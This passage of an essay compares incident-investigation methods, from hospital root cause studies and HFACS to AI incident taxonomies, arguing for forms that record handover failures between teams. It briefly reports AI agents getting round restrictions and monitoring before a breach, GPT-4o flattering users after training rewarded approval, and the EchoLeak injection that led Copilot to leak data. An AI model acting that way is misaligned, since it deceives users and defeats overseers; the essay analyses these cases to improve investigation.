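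*Risk Controls Identified in Action Plans Following Serious Incident Investigations* (2024), a later British study, compares the causes investigators found with the remedies proposed for them. It covers 126 action plans from one hospital organisation over three years. Of the 822 proposed remedies, 74% were weak. They typically focused on individuals, even when the investigators had described the problem as organisational. There was no identifiable remedy for 15% of the contributing factors in the reports. A better template field for causes would not have helped with either problem, because the investigators had already recorded the causes.

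In the largest recent study, *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025) analysed 300 investigations of the most serious incidents from 56 Australian health services. They classified the contributing factors by level of the health system, and 47% of the classifications were at the level of the person. They rated 43% of the recommendations as weak and 51% as medium, leaving about 6% as strong.

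The 47% of factors at the "person" level may not all blame individuals, because that level includes communication within the care team. If one nurse never told the next about an allergy, the researchers could have counted the failed handover under "person". The 47% may therefore include some failures between teams. The problem is with the classification, not the investigators, and an AI company would create the same confusion by filing "the researchers didn't tell security" under human error.

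Records from a South African hospital suggest that investigators often wouldn't record more causes even if the form let them. *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital* covers 200 incidents between 2018 and 2021. More than one contributing factor could apply to an incident, but only 37 incidents had more than one. Of the 252 factors recorded, 48% were staff factors and 9% were organisational. The organisation of teams came up four times. Some of these incidents may have been simple, and a busy nurse filling in a report has less time than an investigator. Even so, allowing more than one factor made little difference if nobody looked for others.

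The NHS offers the closest thing to a comparison of methods, because it recently replaced root cause analysis with an approach in which investigators consider tasks, tools, surroundings, the organisation and outside pressures as well as people. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports from before the change with seven from after it, all from one mental health trust.

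The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on whether the investigators had taken a systems approach, and the average rose from 1.14 in the old reports to 2 in the new ones. The remedies changed much less. Administrative measures, the weakest of three grades, made up 82% of the recommendations in the old reports and 89% in the new ones. Reminding staff of an existing policy or standard was the most common type in both. The number of remedies that involved working across teams or organisations rose from five to seven, but their share fell from 9% to 5% because the new reports contained more than twice as many recommendations.

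This doesn't prove that the change failed. With seven reports on each side, one unusual case could shift the percentages. The incidents also differed: the new reports all concerned deaths or homicides, while the old ones included a medication error and a case of aggression. The trust had also only just introduced the new approach. But the scoring tool was built for systems-based reports, which put the old ones at a disadvantage. The safest reading is that a new method can fairly quickly change how investigators describe an incident, but changing what the organisation does about it takes longer.

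A more basic problem with using any of these studies as evidence is that the share of weak remedies does not measure failures between teams. A weekly meeting between two departments can address poor handovers, but researchers would not rate it as a strong remedy because it depends on people turning up and paying attention. A lock on a medicine cabinet is a strong remedy and may involve only one team. The hospital studies show that investigators tend to focus on individuals and recommend advice. They include no count of the failures between teams that investigators missed, and nobody could count these from the reports alone, because a reader can't see what the investigator left out.

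The grades also don't measure results. They are predictions of which remedies should work, based largely on experience in engineering. Challinor and colleagues point out that physical barriers suit stable hazards better than mental healthcare, where staff have to use judgement and patients make their own choices. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again. In one of the studies it covers, local managers rated the effects of 277 completed actions, 47% as "much better" and 37% as "better". That is encouraging, but the managers probably judged changes in their own hospitals less harshly than outsiders would have.

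### Software, and the teams that build it

Software companies resemble AI developers more than hospitals do, and Google has published a rare count of the causes of its incidents. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) reports the company's analysis of thousands of its postmortems from about seven years, which was possible because its engineers used a standard template. The most common root causes were software (about 41%), failures in the development process (20%), complex system behaviour (17%), deployment planning (7%) and network failure (3%).

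The fixed template was useful because nobody could have extracted these figures from thousands of free-form essays. Encouragingly, a company of engineers attributed a fifth of its outages to the way it develops software. But none of the five categories specifically covers handovers. If one team changed a service without telling another that relied on it, the engineer could reasonably choose software, development process, complex behaviour or deployment planning. The published totals can't show how often this happened, or how many outages had more than one root cause.

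A Google outage in December 2020 illustrates the difficulty. Gmail, YouTube and other services that require a login stopped working for most of an hour. According to Google's public account, the company had been moving its login service to a new system for allocating computing resources, but part of the old system stayed in place and wrongly reported that the login service was using no resources. Automated tools, working roughly as intended on that information, reduced the service's allowance, and logins failed.

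*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang et al., EuroSys 2023) analyses 120 failures in widely used open-source systems for storing and processing data. Each failure came from the interaction between two systems. For instance, one system may write data in a form that the other reads differently. Developers who test each system separately can easily miss such a fault.

The study supports the idea that important failures can lie between components, but its 120 cases are not necessarily all failures between teams. One team may run both systems and misunderstand how they interact, and two teams can fail each other over a single system, as happened at OpenAI. Google's account of its outage describes systems and doesn't establish whether the people responsible for them had failed to talk.

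Researchers have to ask people for evidence about teams. Nahar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations that build products with machine learning for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. They found recurring difficulties at three points: when teams agree on what the product must do, when they obtain and share data, and when software engineers build a finished model into the product. Most concerned communication, documentation, engineering and process.

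One would expect handovers to fail under these conditions, and the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside evaluator seems to be a problem of the same kind. But the interviews were about everyday work rather than incidents. They can show that such problems are familiar to people who build these systems, but not how often the problems cause harm or whether an incident report would have mentioned them. The interviews also predate the AI agents involved in the 2026 incidents, though there is little reason to think that agents have made coordination between people easier.

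No study has yet compared templates on the same AI incidents, though the experiment would not be difficult. A researcher could plant a failed handover between teams in the records of several realistic incidents, give the same records to investigators from different companies, and randomly assign each investigator a form. Some forms would have space for one cause and others for several, and some would include a direct question about who had handed what to whom. The researcher could then count how many investigators found the failed handover, how many found it but left it off the form, and how many reported one in records where the teams had communicated well.

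## When is one person's decision the right cause to name?

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake of reporting a failure between teams when one person's decision mattered more. Almost every large company has handovers that could be better, so anyone who looks for a bad one after an accident will probably find one.

### A landing in Bangkok

On 23 September 1999 a Boeing 747 was about to land at Bangkok in very heavy rain after a troubled approach. The captain told the first officer to go around (break off the landing and climb away). About four seconds later he changed his mind and pulled back the thrust levers, without saying so or taking over the controls. The aircraft landed too far along the wet runway and slid off the end. The accident substantially damaged the aircraft, but nobody on board reported a serious injury.

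The Australian investigators used Reason's model and found faults in the company's procedures and training for landing on waterlogged runways. Young, Shorrock and colleagues (2004), in *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?*, argue that these faults "pale in significance" beside what the captain did. His reversal went against his training and experience, so they think the inquiry should have focused on why he made it. They warn that investigators who apply the model too rigidly can end up in a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders".

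Young and colleagues go too far when they add that, if the captain acted irrationally, none of the latent failures is relevant. A crew that touches down late on a wet runway still has to stop the aircraft, and better training might have helped this one do so. Calling the captain irrational also explains little. Dekker writes in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that human error "demands an explanation". Young and colleagues suspect stress, fatigue and perhaps panic, and an investigator could trace fatigue back to whoever drew up the roster. But they are right that a report can list real faults in an organisation and still mislead readers about why an accident happened.

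By then Reason had doubts of his own. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of the Swiss cheese model, quote his warning from 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. At two conferences in 2003, according to Young and colleagues, he listed five concerns about such remote factors:

- they have little specific connection with the accident;
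- managers cannot control them and mostly cannot fix them;
- many systems share them;
- the more exhaustive the inquiry, the more likely it is to find them;
- they are present on ordinary days as well as before accidents.

The last of these is the hardest to answer. Suppose an AI company releases 200 updates in a year without testing the changes in any of them together, and one update causes harm. The particular pair of changes in that update explains why it failed when the other 199 did not. The missing joint test cannot explain this, because all 200 lacked one. But it may well explain why the company has a harmful update every year or so, and the company needs to know that to have fewer. In the same 1997 book, Reason still thought that finding and removing latent conditions was the best way to make a system safer, and Young and colleagues agree with him.

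A failure between teams can also be close to the incident. Competition between AI developers is a remote factor, since every developer faces it and no manager can end it. But the sighting of an OpenAI agent on the message board in May, news of which never reached the security leaders, was a specific event inside one company about six weeks before the breach. Reason's concerns still set a reasonable standard of proof. An investigator who blames a handover should be able to say what information was missing, who needed it and what they would probably have done with it.

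### The problem of many hands

Another argument for naming decisions is accountability, because shared work can leave no one person responsible for its result. Peerally and colleagues saw this "problem of many hands" in hospital investigations, and the political philosopher Dennis Thompson has written about it since *The Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if an inquiry holds only the organisation responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did.

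Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act been enough to produce the outcome. This covers the cases of overdetermination that the but-for test misses. Otherwise, people in large organisations could excuse themselves by saying, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Whoever approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July could perhaps say this truthfully, but if it excused them, it would also excuse each possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson also advises investigators to describe the outcome narrowly. Somebody at OpenAI may be responsible for restarting the tests without more monitoring, even if nobody is responsible for the whole breach.

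Thompson's main example of what goes wrong without this is the commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 terrorist attacks, which deliberately assigned no individual blame. One of its two chairs later said that if the report had criticised Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, the New York Times would have written about nothing else. Thompson thinks this restraint seriously weakened the report. It blamed a "failure of imagination", among other things, and wrote of the government's management that "Information was not shared". A reader can't tell from this who had the information, who needed it or whose job to change. OpenAI left a similar gap when it wrote that the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

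Thompson wants inquiries to establish who made which decisions, though he does not insist that they publish names or punish anyone. His reason is that otherwise nobody can tell how much was due to the individuals and how much to the structure they worked in. An investigator of a cross-team failure needs the same facts. She cannot show that the May team had no route to the security leaders unless she knows who saw the agent, whom they told and who could have acted.

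Thompson also accepts that individual mistakes, even added together, are often far less serious than the damage. The philosophers Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for a combination of acts that leads to an outcome for which nobody involved is responsible. The aspirin case may be an example, since perhaps nobody is responsible for the combined effect of the two changes, even though each team is responsible for its own. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and change it, or recommend changes, where necessary. Investigators would then at least know whom to ask about a gap between teams after the next accident.

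### Error, shortcut or recklessness

A blameless review doesn't suit every case. In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (2009), Wachter and Pronovost argued that medicine needed a better balance between the two, using handwashing as their example. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician accountability for violation of safety rules* (2009), Wachter complained that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30 to 70% of the time. Whenever he asked about it, people told him they were trying to fix the system, yet he saw gel dispensers every two feet. His own hospital would suspend him for not signing his discharge dictations, but he could skip handwashing for five years without consequences.

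They did not want hospitals to punish every lapse. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, gives their six conditions for considering it:

1. The safety problem is important.
2. Strong evidence shows that the required practice reduces harm.
3. Staff have learned about the practice and the evidence.
4. The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any side effects.
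5. Staff understand what they will have to answer for.
6. The hospital checks compliance fairly and openly.

These conditions probably did not hold for the OpenAI staff who advised on 27 June that the evaluation could continue, since in August the company was still working out which behaviour its staff must escalate. The decision to change Grok's prompt in May 2025 is a better candidate for a root cause, because the person who made the change bypassed an existing review.

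Reason thought a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable. He proposed a just culture, in which people trust the organisation enough to report safety problems but also know which conduct it will not accept. David Marx, an American lawyer and engineer, turned the idea into three categories. The examples here are invented:

- **Human error** is an inadvertent slip or mistake. An engineer loads last week's configuration file instead of today's.
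- **At-risk behaviour** is a shortcut that the person does not see as risky. She skips the second review of a prompt edit because her team always does so for small edits.
- **Reckless behaviour** is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. She knows that a monitor is the only protection against an agent reaching the internet, and switches it off to meet a deadline.

Marx considers only reckless behaviour blameworthy. The categories are easy to apply to invented engineers because their thoughts are part of the example, but real cases are harder. Wachter describes a 36-year-old man who hit his head playing basketball. A doctor at his local hospital, which had no brain scanner, twice asked a neurologist at a regional hospital to take him, but the neurologist refused. Another doctor at the regional hospital eventually accepted him. That night the patient grew much worse.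 The neurologist, reached at home, said he would see him in the morning, but by then the patient had died of a stroke.

Wachter regards the neurologist's failure to come in as a personal one, which seems right, but it is less clear that he was reckless. He said that a normal scan and examination made an emergency unlikely, and if he believed that, he misjudged the risk rather than ignored it. The local doctor also had no way to appeal against his refusals, a failure between the two hospitals that would remain if the neurologist lost his job.

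Some hospitals use a substitution test, in which they consider whether people with similar experience and training would probably make the same mistake in the same circumstances. If so, punishing one person does little to prevent the next mistake. But a whole profession can share a bad habit. If most doctors in a hospital skip handwashing, someone who applies the test carelessly would excuse them all.

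People also disagree about who should draw the line. Wachter cites a 2010 survey in which more than two-thirds of American doctors said they had a duty to report an impaired or incompetent colleague. A third of those who knew of such a colleague admitted that they hadn't reported them. Hospitals also have a stake in the decision. Some disciplined nurses for recklessness but not doctors, most of whom were self-employed and could take their patients, and the revenue, elsewhere. AI developers would be similarly tempted to spare a researcher who was at fault if a rival was eager to hire them. Wachter and Pronovost warned that if doctors did not enforce their own rules, regulators and legislators would do it more crudely.

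*In the Literature* (2011), an article in the AMA Journal of Ethics, contrasts their approach with that of the surgeon Atul Gawande, who would hold the whole team accountable. Clinicians may find Gawande's approach easier to accept, but it can bring back the problem of many hands.

### Findings that somebody can act on

A named decision often suggests an obvious fix. For example, if a manager approved a test without monitoring, the company can require monitoring before the next approval. A recommendation to "improve communication" between teams gives staff no specific change to make. But investigators can write vague or specific findings about both single decisions and failures between teams.

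| Type of cause | Vague finding | Specific finding |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision | On-call staff should use better judgement | On-call staff must pause a run if an agent has unexplained internet access |
| Cross-team failure | Teams should communicate better | Anyone who sees an agent get round a restriction must tell the security duty officer that day, and the duty officer may stop the run |

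The vague findings are useless for the same reason, since nobody could check a year later whether the company had acted on them. Thompson's account of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill describes a specific failure of coordination. When the rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, the workers did not know who was in charge on board. Several companies shared the work, so a rule establishing who was in charge would have been a concrete cross-team remedy.

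Making one person accountable does not always work. In a study of how to assign responsibility in teams, Li and Schnedler found that making a single member accountable is more attractive in more cohesive teams. In less cohesive teams, getting the others to cooperate takes more time or effort. A duty officer who depends on alerts from five teams that barely know each other may therefore need the power to demand those alerts.

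### Decisions at the top

Investigators who write about "schedule pressure" or "understaffing" can make these sound like conditions nobody chose. But someone set the schedule, and someone approved the number of staff. Leaving those people out of a systems account hides their decisions as much as blaming the on-call engineer hides problems in the system.

Reason's approach doesn't require this omission. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he thought people higher in an organisation had more potential to create latent conditions. He first called these "latent errors", but changed the term on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. The new term is fairer to managers whose decisions were reasonable, but it makes it easier to forget that someone made a decision. Senior people can break rules, too. In slides on accident prevention at Shell, Hudson (2014) noted that violations were a common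 immediate cause of accidents and that some violators were more senior.

Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, managers let engineers use riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards allowed. The national commission on the spill found that many of the decisions that increased the risk clearly saved the companies significant time and money. Thompson argues that executives are responsible for such shortcuts if they should have known that strong incentives to finish quickly make them likely. This holds even if, as executives often say, they could not have foreseen a particular shortcut on a particular day.

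The AI cases include such decisions. Someone at Anthropic must have set or allowed a pace of adding new training environments that the vetting couldn't match. OpenAI's executives reportedly put the release schedule ahead of two employees' worries about monitoring. Neither choice was necessarily unreasonable when it was made, because delays have downsides and executives hear about many risks that never turn into accidents. Thompson advises specifying which alternatives were realistically available, which exposes executives' decisions but also protects them from being judged in hindsight.

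### Does the decision explain the incident?

Thompson's criteria, the substitution test and Reason's concerns about remote factors can be combined into four questions about any decision that looks like a root cause:

1. Could the person realistically have done something else?
2. Did they know enough to see the danger, or would they have known if they had asked reasonable questions?
3. Would a competent colleague with the same information and under the same pressure have chosen differently?
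4. Would that other choice have prevented the harm, rather than delayed it or moved it elsewhere?

If all four answers are yes, the decision explains the incident, at least in part. A clear no to any of them suggests that the decision is mainly where the incident surfaced. The investigator should then ask the same questions about whoever set the conditions for that decision. She can stop when she reaches factors that nobody in the organisation could have changed, or that she cannot connect to this particular incident.

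The third question is about a competent colleague, and the person who would otherwise have been on duty may not be one. If the question were about that person, anyone in a department with bad habits could again use the defence that someone else would have done the same.

| Decision | Could have done otherwise? | Knew enough? | Competent colleague would differ? | Harm prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
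| Captain's reversal, Bangkok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| Grok prompt edit, May 2025 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI on-call advice, 27 June | Unclear who could stop the run | Unclear | Unclear | Probably only delayed |
| OpenAI restart, 7 July | Yes | Not about the agents' messages | Perhaps, by asking for more monitoring | Only delayed, unless OpenAI added safeguards |
| OpenAI executives' reported reply about monitoring | Yes | They had a general warning | Probably | Quite possibly |

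The last row is the least documented because it relies on what employees told The New York Times. Even so, the executives' reply comes closer to explaining the Hugging Face breach than the advice of 27 June does, because better monitoring might have caught the agents in time, while a short pause would probably only have delayed them. The answers would be different if the executives had ordered better monitoring and another team had failed to switch it on.

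## Which classifications of causes could replace a single-cause field?

An investigator of the Hugging Face breach might want to name two causes: the executives' reported reply about monitoring, and the sighting in May that never reached the security leaders. She could record only one of them in a single-cause field. A classification of causes (a fixed list of cause types) would let her record both, if she is allowed to choose more than one type, and the company could then count the causes of each type over a year. The list helps with failures between teams only if it includes a type for them.

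### Four levels from aviation

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is older and better tested than any scheme for AI. The US Navy and Marine Corps introduced it in 1997, and researchers have since applied it to airlines, railways and air traffic control. Its designers turned Reason's active failures and latent conditions into four levels, which Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, describe in detail:

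1. Unsafe acts by pilots and other front-line staff. These are either errors (of skill, decision or perception) or violations of the rules.
2. Preconditions for unsafe acts, such as fatigue, bad weather or confusing controls. Poor communication and teamwork also belong here, under "crew resource management".
3. Unsafe supervision, such as inadequate training, risky scheduling or a known problem that a supervisor did not correct.
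4. Organisational influences. These cover resources, "organisational climate" (which includes the chain of command and channels of communication) and "operational process" (which includes procedures, time pressure and safety oversight).

Coders usually work from a finished accident report, so the report has to cover management as well as the cockpit. Even when it does, they may put a failed handover on level 2, 3 or 4. *Routes to failure* (Li, Harris and Yu, 2008) applied HFACS to 41 accidents and reportable incidents involving Taiwanese civil aircraft. One was a runway incursion during construction work at an airport shared by civil and military authorities. The paper classified the two authorities' failure to coordinate properly before the work began as inadequate supervision (level 3), and the lack of communication between air traffic controllers and workers on the ground as crew resource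 management (level 2). In another accident, an airliner broke up in flight because of a faulty repair 22 years earlier. The paper also classified a failure of communication between two maintenance departments as crew resource management, although neither department worked in the cockpit.

Each of these choices is defensible. But an airline could not use the HFACS totals to find out how often its departments failed to communicate, because the crew resource management category also covers cases where two pilots don't listen to each other.

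### Few organisational causes, or few in the reports?

Shappell and colleagues used HFACS to classify 1,020 American commercial aviation accidents from 1990 to 2002, all of which involved an error by the crew or a supervisor. At least one skill-based error occurred in 56.5% of the accidents, and a decision error in 36.7%. Among the organisational causes, operational process appeared in 4.9%, and resource management and organisational climate in 0.4% each, so fewer than 6% of the accidents had any of the three.

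Li and colleagues found organisational influences in 68.3% of the accidents they studied in Taiwan. A 2005 study of 48 accidents in India, which Shappell and colleagues cite, found them in 52%.

The gap may reflect real differences between airlines in the three countries. Most of the American accidents also involved commuter aircraft, many of them flown by a single pilot for a small company. But even among the 181 American accidents involving larger carriers, the organisational categories reach at most 14%, so the commuter accidents explain only a little of the gap.

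The method probably explains more. In the American study, pilots trained in HFACS could classify only the causes that the National Transportation Safety Board, the official investigator, had already named, so they could not add an organisational cause that the board had left out. In Taiwan, the coders read the full report of each accident and marked every category as present or absent. None of the 1,020 American accidents was classified under "failed to correct known problems", compared with 15 of the 41 in Taiwan. The American figure is especially hard to take at face value, because supervisors are unlikely to have corrected every problem they knew about for 13 years.

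Shappell and colleagues themselves asked whether investigators were under-reporting the part played by middle and upper management, and suggested reviewing how investigators learn to look for it. The Taiwanese figure may be too high, because coders with a category for organisational problems may find them too readily, a danger Reason saw in exhaustive inquiries. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to code the same accidents by both methods.

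An AI developer could easily repeat the American result. If it applied HFACS to old incident reports in which engineers had named only bugs and misconfigurations, it would find few organisational causes, because a new classification can't recover what the original investigators left out. Its managers might then conclude that the organisation was fine.

### Do two coders choose the same category?

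A count of causes is useful only if different people would classify the same incident in roughly the same way. The simplest measure of this is the percentage of incidents that two people classify the same way, but it can be very misleading for rare causes.

Suppose two coders at an AI company review 100 incidents and each finds a failed handover in 10, but only 4 of these are the same incidents. They agree that those 4 had a failed handover and that 84 others did not, so they agree on 88% of the incidents. This sounds good, but two people who each chose 10 incidents at random would agree on about 82%, because most incidents would be on neither list. Researchers correct for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

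kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Li and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

Li and colleagues' own two coders had trained together and had already classified 523 air force accidents, yet kappa exceeded 0.40 for only half of the 18 categories. All four supervision categories fell short, as did resource management, at 0.26. Operational process reached 0.51 and crew resource management 0.46. Kappa can also understate agreement when a cause is very rare. For one such category, the coders agreed on 95% of the accidents, but kappa was zero. Li and colleagues therefore also reported simple percentage agreement, which ranged from 63% to 95%, and considered it acceptable.

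Shappell and colleagues reported more than 85% agreement among the pilots across all categories combined. That figure doesn't show how well the pilots agreed on the few organisational causes in the data.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker made a deeper criticism of HFACS in 2001. According to Li and colleagues, he argued that putting an error in a category does not explain it, and that HFACS merely moves human error from the cockpit to higher up in the organisation. He is right that a label explains nothing by itself. "Inadequate supervision" is no more informative than "pilot error" unless the report also describes what the supervisor failed to do and why. But a safety manager may still want to know that the same label has appeared in nine reports this year, so that she can read them together.

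### Classifications made for AI

Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (2023), designed a scheme for outsiders, who usually have only news articles to work from. The scheme labels incidents in the AI Incident Database by the system's goal, the methods behind it and the technical causes of the failure. The goal is usually obvious from the articles. The annotator then infers the likely methods and causes from expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal.

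In one example, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Under the scheme, the goal is translation, the methods include a neural network, and the failure causes are biased and limited training data. These labels may well explain the bad translation, but the scheme has no category for why the police arrested a man because of it.

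In Pittaras and McGregor's classification, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", link it to a passage in the source and explain their reasoning. In the first 41 incidents, they gave an average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, and slightly more than half of all labels were only "potential". Annotators consult earlier labels, so a wrong guess about one incident could influence guesses about later ones. The causes are all technical, so none of them covers a failed handover. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that safe design also depends on organisational processes, and planned to bring in experts on governance and human factors.

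The causal scheme of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, is much simpler. A coder records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The scheme needs little data, which makes it practical for large collections, and the related AI Incident Tracker uses it. But if the May team at OpenAI mistakenly failed to pass on its sighting, a coder would label the cause human, unintentional and before deployment, the same as for an engineer's typing error in a test configuration.

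The AI Incident Database hosts both schemes, along with one for types of harm, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the three to the whole database. They don't see the variety as a problem, because classifying harms and classifying causes serve different purposes.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's framework for AI agents requires much more information. It divides causes into three kinds and links each to the records an investigator would need.

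| Kind of factor | What it covers | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools and users) | System documentation, change logs, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | An unclear or conflicting task, faulty or unsafe tools, poor or malicious information | User prompts, web pages and other outside content, tool versions and errors |
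| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions |

The model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three kinds of cause. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public information suggested that the scaffolding had not filtered out the instructions, but it did not show whether the model had mistaken them for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Microsoft might be able to tell from the model's written reasoning, although such reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

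Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as an inspiration and describe accidents as a chain that runs "from organizational practices through individual cognitive error". But the full list of factors in their appendix begins with training data and has no entry for staffing, approvals, supervision or handovers. They call the list incomplete and want reporters to be able to identify new system factors, so an investigator could add one of these, but she would have to think of it herself.

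The change logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend have the same gap. They describe what changed in the training or the code, but not who approved the change or which other teams knew about it. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve some of this organisational context too, including oversight structures and how decisions are approved and escalated.

### The flattering model, coded three ways

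The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a good test of these schemes because the company described both a technical cause and a decision. The codings below are illustrative, although Ezell and colleagues treat the incident as an example of a system factor.

| What OpenAI described | HFACS | Pittaras and McGregor | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new training signal, based on users' ratings, favoured agreeable answers | Technological environment (level 2), at a stretch | A poorly chosen training objective, marked "potential" | System factor: feedback rewarded the wrong goal |
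| No test measured flattery | Operational process (level 4) | Inadequate testing, if the annotator considers this technical | No category |
| OpenAI launched the update despite some testers' doubts | Decision error (level 1) | No category | No category |
| Testers' doubts were not grounds for stopping a launch | Operational process (level 4) | No category | No category |

HFACS fits the launch best. The decision was an honest mistake that followed from a plan, which closely matches Shappell and colleagues' definition of a decision error. The fit is still awkward, because HFACS was made for organisations with pilots at the bottom and executives at the top. If senior managers approved the launch, a coder could reasonably move the decision from level 1 to level 4, and it would then appear in OpenAI's statistics as an organisational cause instead of an individual error.

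HFACS captures the training much less well. A coder could put the new signal under "technological environment", which covers the design of equipment and automation, but an engineer could not learn from that label what to repair. Ezell and colleagues' appendix is far more exact, listing feedback that sets "an undesirable proxy goal" and giving the pursuit of human approval as an example. A coder might also add a contextual factor for ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, though OpenAI had little evidence that memory mattered. Recording a cognitive error would add nothing, because "the model put pleasing the user first" only restates what went wrong.

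With Pittaras and McGregor's scheme, the coder can record how sure she is of a cause. OpenAI certainly added the signal but only thought that it had weakened the main signal, so "potential" is the right label. But the scheme would leave out almost everything about the launch.

None of the codings includes a failure between the teams that made the separate changes. HFACS has a place to record one, unlike either of the AI schemes. But OpenAI hasn't published whether those teams compared their work, so a coder who recorded such a failure would be guessing.

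### Boundaries between programs and between people

Newer classifications of AI failures often include failures of coordination, but usually between pieces of software. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classifies 150 incidents in systems made of several AI components by the boundary between components where the failure began. Its 23 types of failure fall into five groups: retrieval, generation, tools, orchestration and integration.

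In one incident, a company's system searched a collection of documents and wrote answers from what it found. It searched by converting documents and users' questions into comparable lists of numbers. A scheduled job switched to a different model for converting the documents, but the company kept the old model for the questions, so the numbers were no longer comparable. Every component was running normally by its own measures, and the system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained.

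This is a good reason to classify incidents by boundaries. Failures in which the system kept producing plausible but wrong output made up 51% of the 150 incidents and took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. But Paul and Nandy's label for the incident, a stale index, doesn't show whether one engineer forgot the second half of a job or two teams each thought the other was handling it. They exclude organisational failures, such as missing instructions or poor communication during an incident, and refer readers to Popchanovska and colleagues (2026) for those. That study drew on 9,705 incidents reported in the media, but it classified ways of reducing harm rather than causes.

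Some classifications include failures between parties other than a developer's teams. MAST, a 2025 classification by Cemri and colleagues, covers 14 ways in which groups of AI agents fail, including failures of coordination. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that MAST deals with coordination among agents rather than with people, and proposes a classification of failures between an agent and its user. A company that borrowed a "coordination failure" category from MAST would need to make clear that it meant agents, or a manager might think the company was already counting failed handovers between staff.

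*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) has a field for the cause of failure, with options such as misconfiguration, maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related causes. An investigator could put a failed handover under "human-related", but it would be hard to find among all the other human mistakes.

### What a better form would need

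A developer could combine the technical detail of Ezell and colleagues' framework with the upper levels of HFACS, but would still have to decide how investigators should fill in the form.

Allowing several causes doesn't ensure that people will record more than one. In the South African hospital records, staff could enter several factors but mostly entered one. Li and colleagues' coders had to mark every category as present or absent, which made them consider each one, and they recorded an average of eight causes per accident. A developer's form could add a third answer, "not investigated", to show whether investigators looked for a supervision problem and found none or never looked for one. But investigators dislike long forms, and tired ones may tick "absent" eighteen times without considering each category, so a developer might reserve the full list for serious incidents.

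The form also needs a separate field for interfaces, the places where components, teams or companies depend on one another. HFACS totals hide failed handovers because coders spread them over three levels. If investigators could attach an interface entry to a cause on any level, the company could count them all. For the aspirin case, the entry might be:

- **Components:** the conversation summaries and the allergy question
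- **Teams:** memory and dialogue
- **What was missing:** a test of both changes in one long conversation
- **Who was responsible for it:** nobody
- **What it would have changed:** someone would probably have found the fault before the update

Listing components and teams on separate lines prevents the confusion in the newer AI schemes. For the mismatched search system, an investigator could fill in the first line at once but would have to ask around to fill in the second. The last line is needed because almost every company has an imperfect handover somewhere, and an investigator filling in a field about handovers will be tempted to blame one. If she can't say what a better handover would have changed, she should leave the handover out of the causes.

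Pittaras and McGregor's labels "known" and "potential" are worth copying, but each cause needs two labels, one for whether the factor was present and one for whether it contributed. In the GPT-4o case, the new training signal was certainly present, but it only probably contributed. It is fairly clear that the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July contributed, but unclear what the people who approved it knew. Each label should also be dated. In July, Anthropic blamed its evaluation incidents mainly on operational failures, and in September it added alignment failures. Dated labels would preserve both judgements and show when the company changed its assessment.

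Before relying on a classification's totals, a developer should have two people classify the same incidents separately and compare the results before discussing them. Paul and Nandy report an excellent kappa of 0.84, but they measured it after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it doesn't show how well two people would agree at first. The coders should preferably come from different teams, because two members of the memory team might both blame the dialogue team for the aspirin incident.

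If reviewers often disagree about a category, the developer can define it better or merge it with another, but each change makes this year's figures harder to compare with last year's. Sidhu and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem for AI in particular, because technical categories go out of date so quickly. Most of today's incidents would fall under "other" in a list of methods drawn up before transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Categories for handovers and approvals should last longer, because companies will presumably still divide work among teams.

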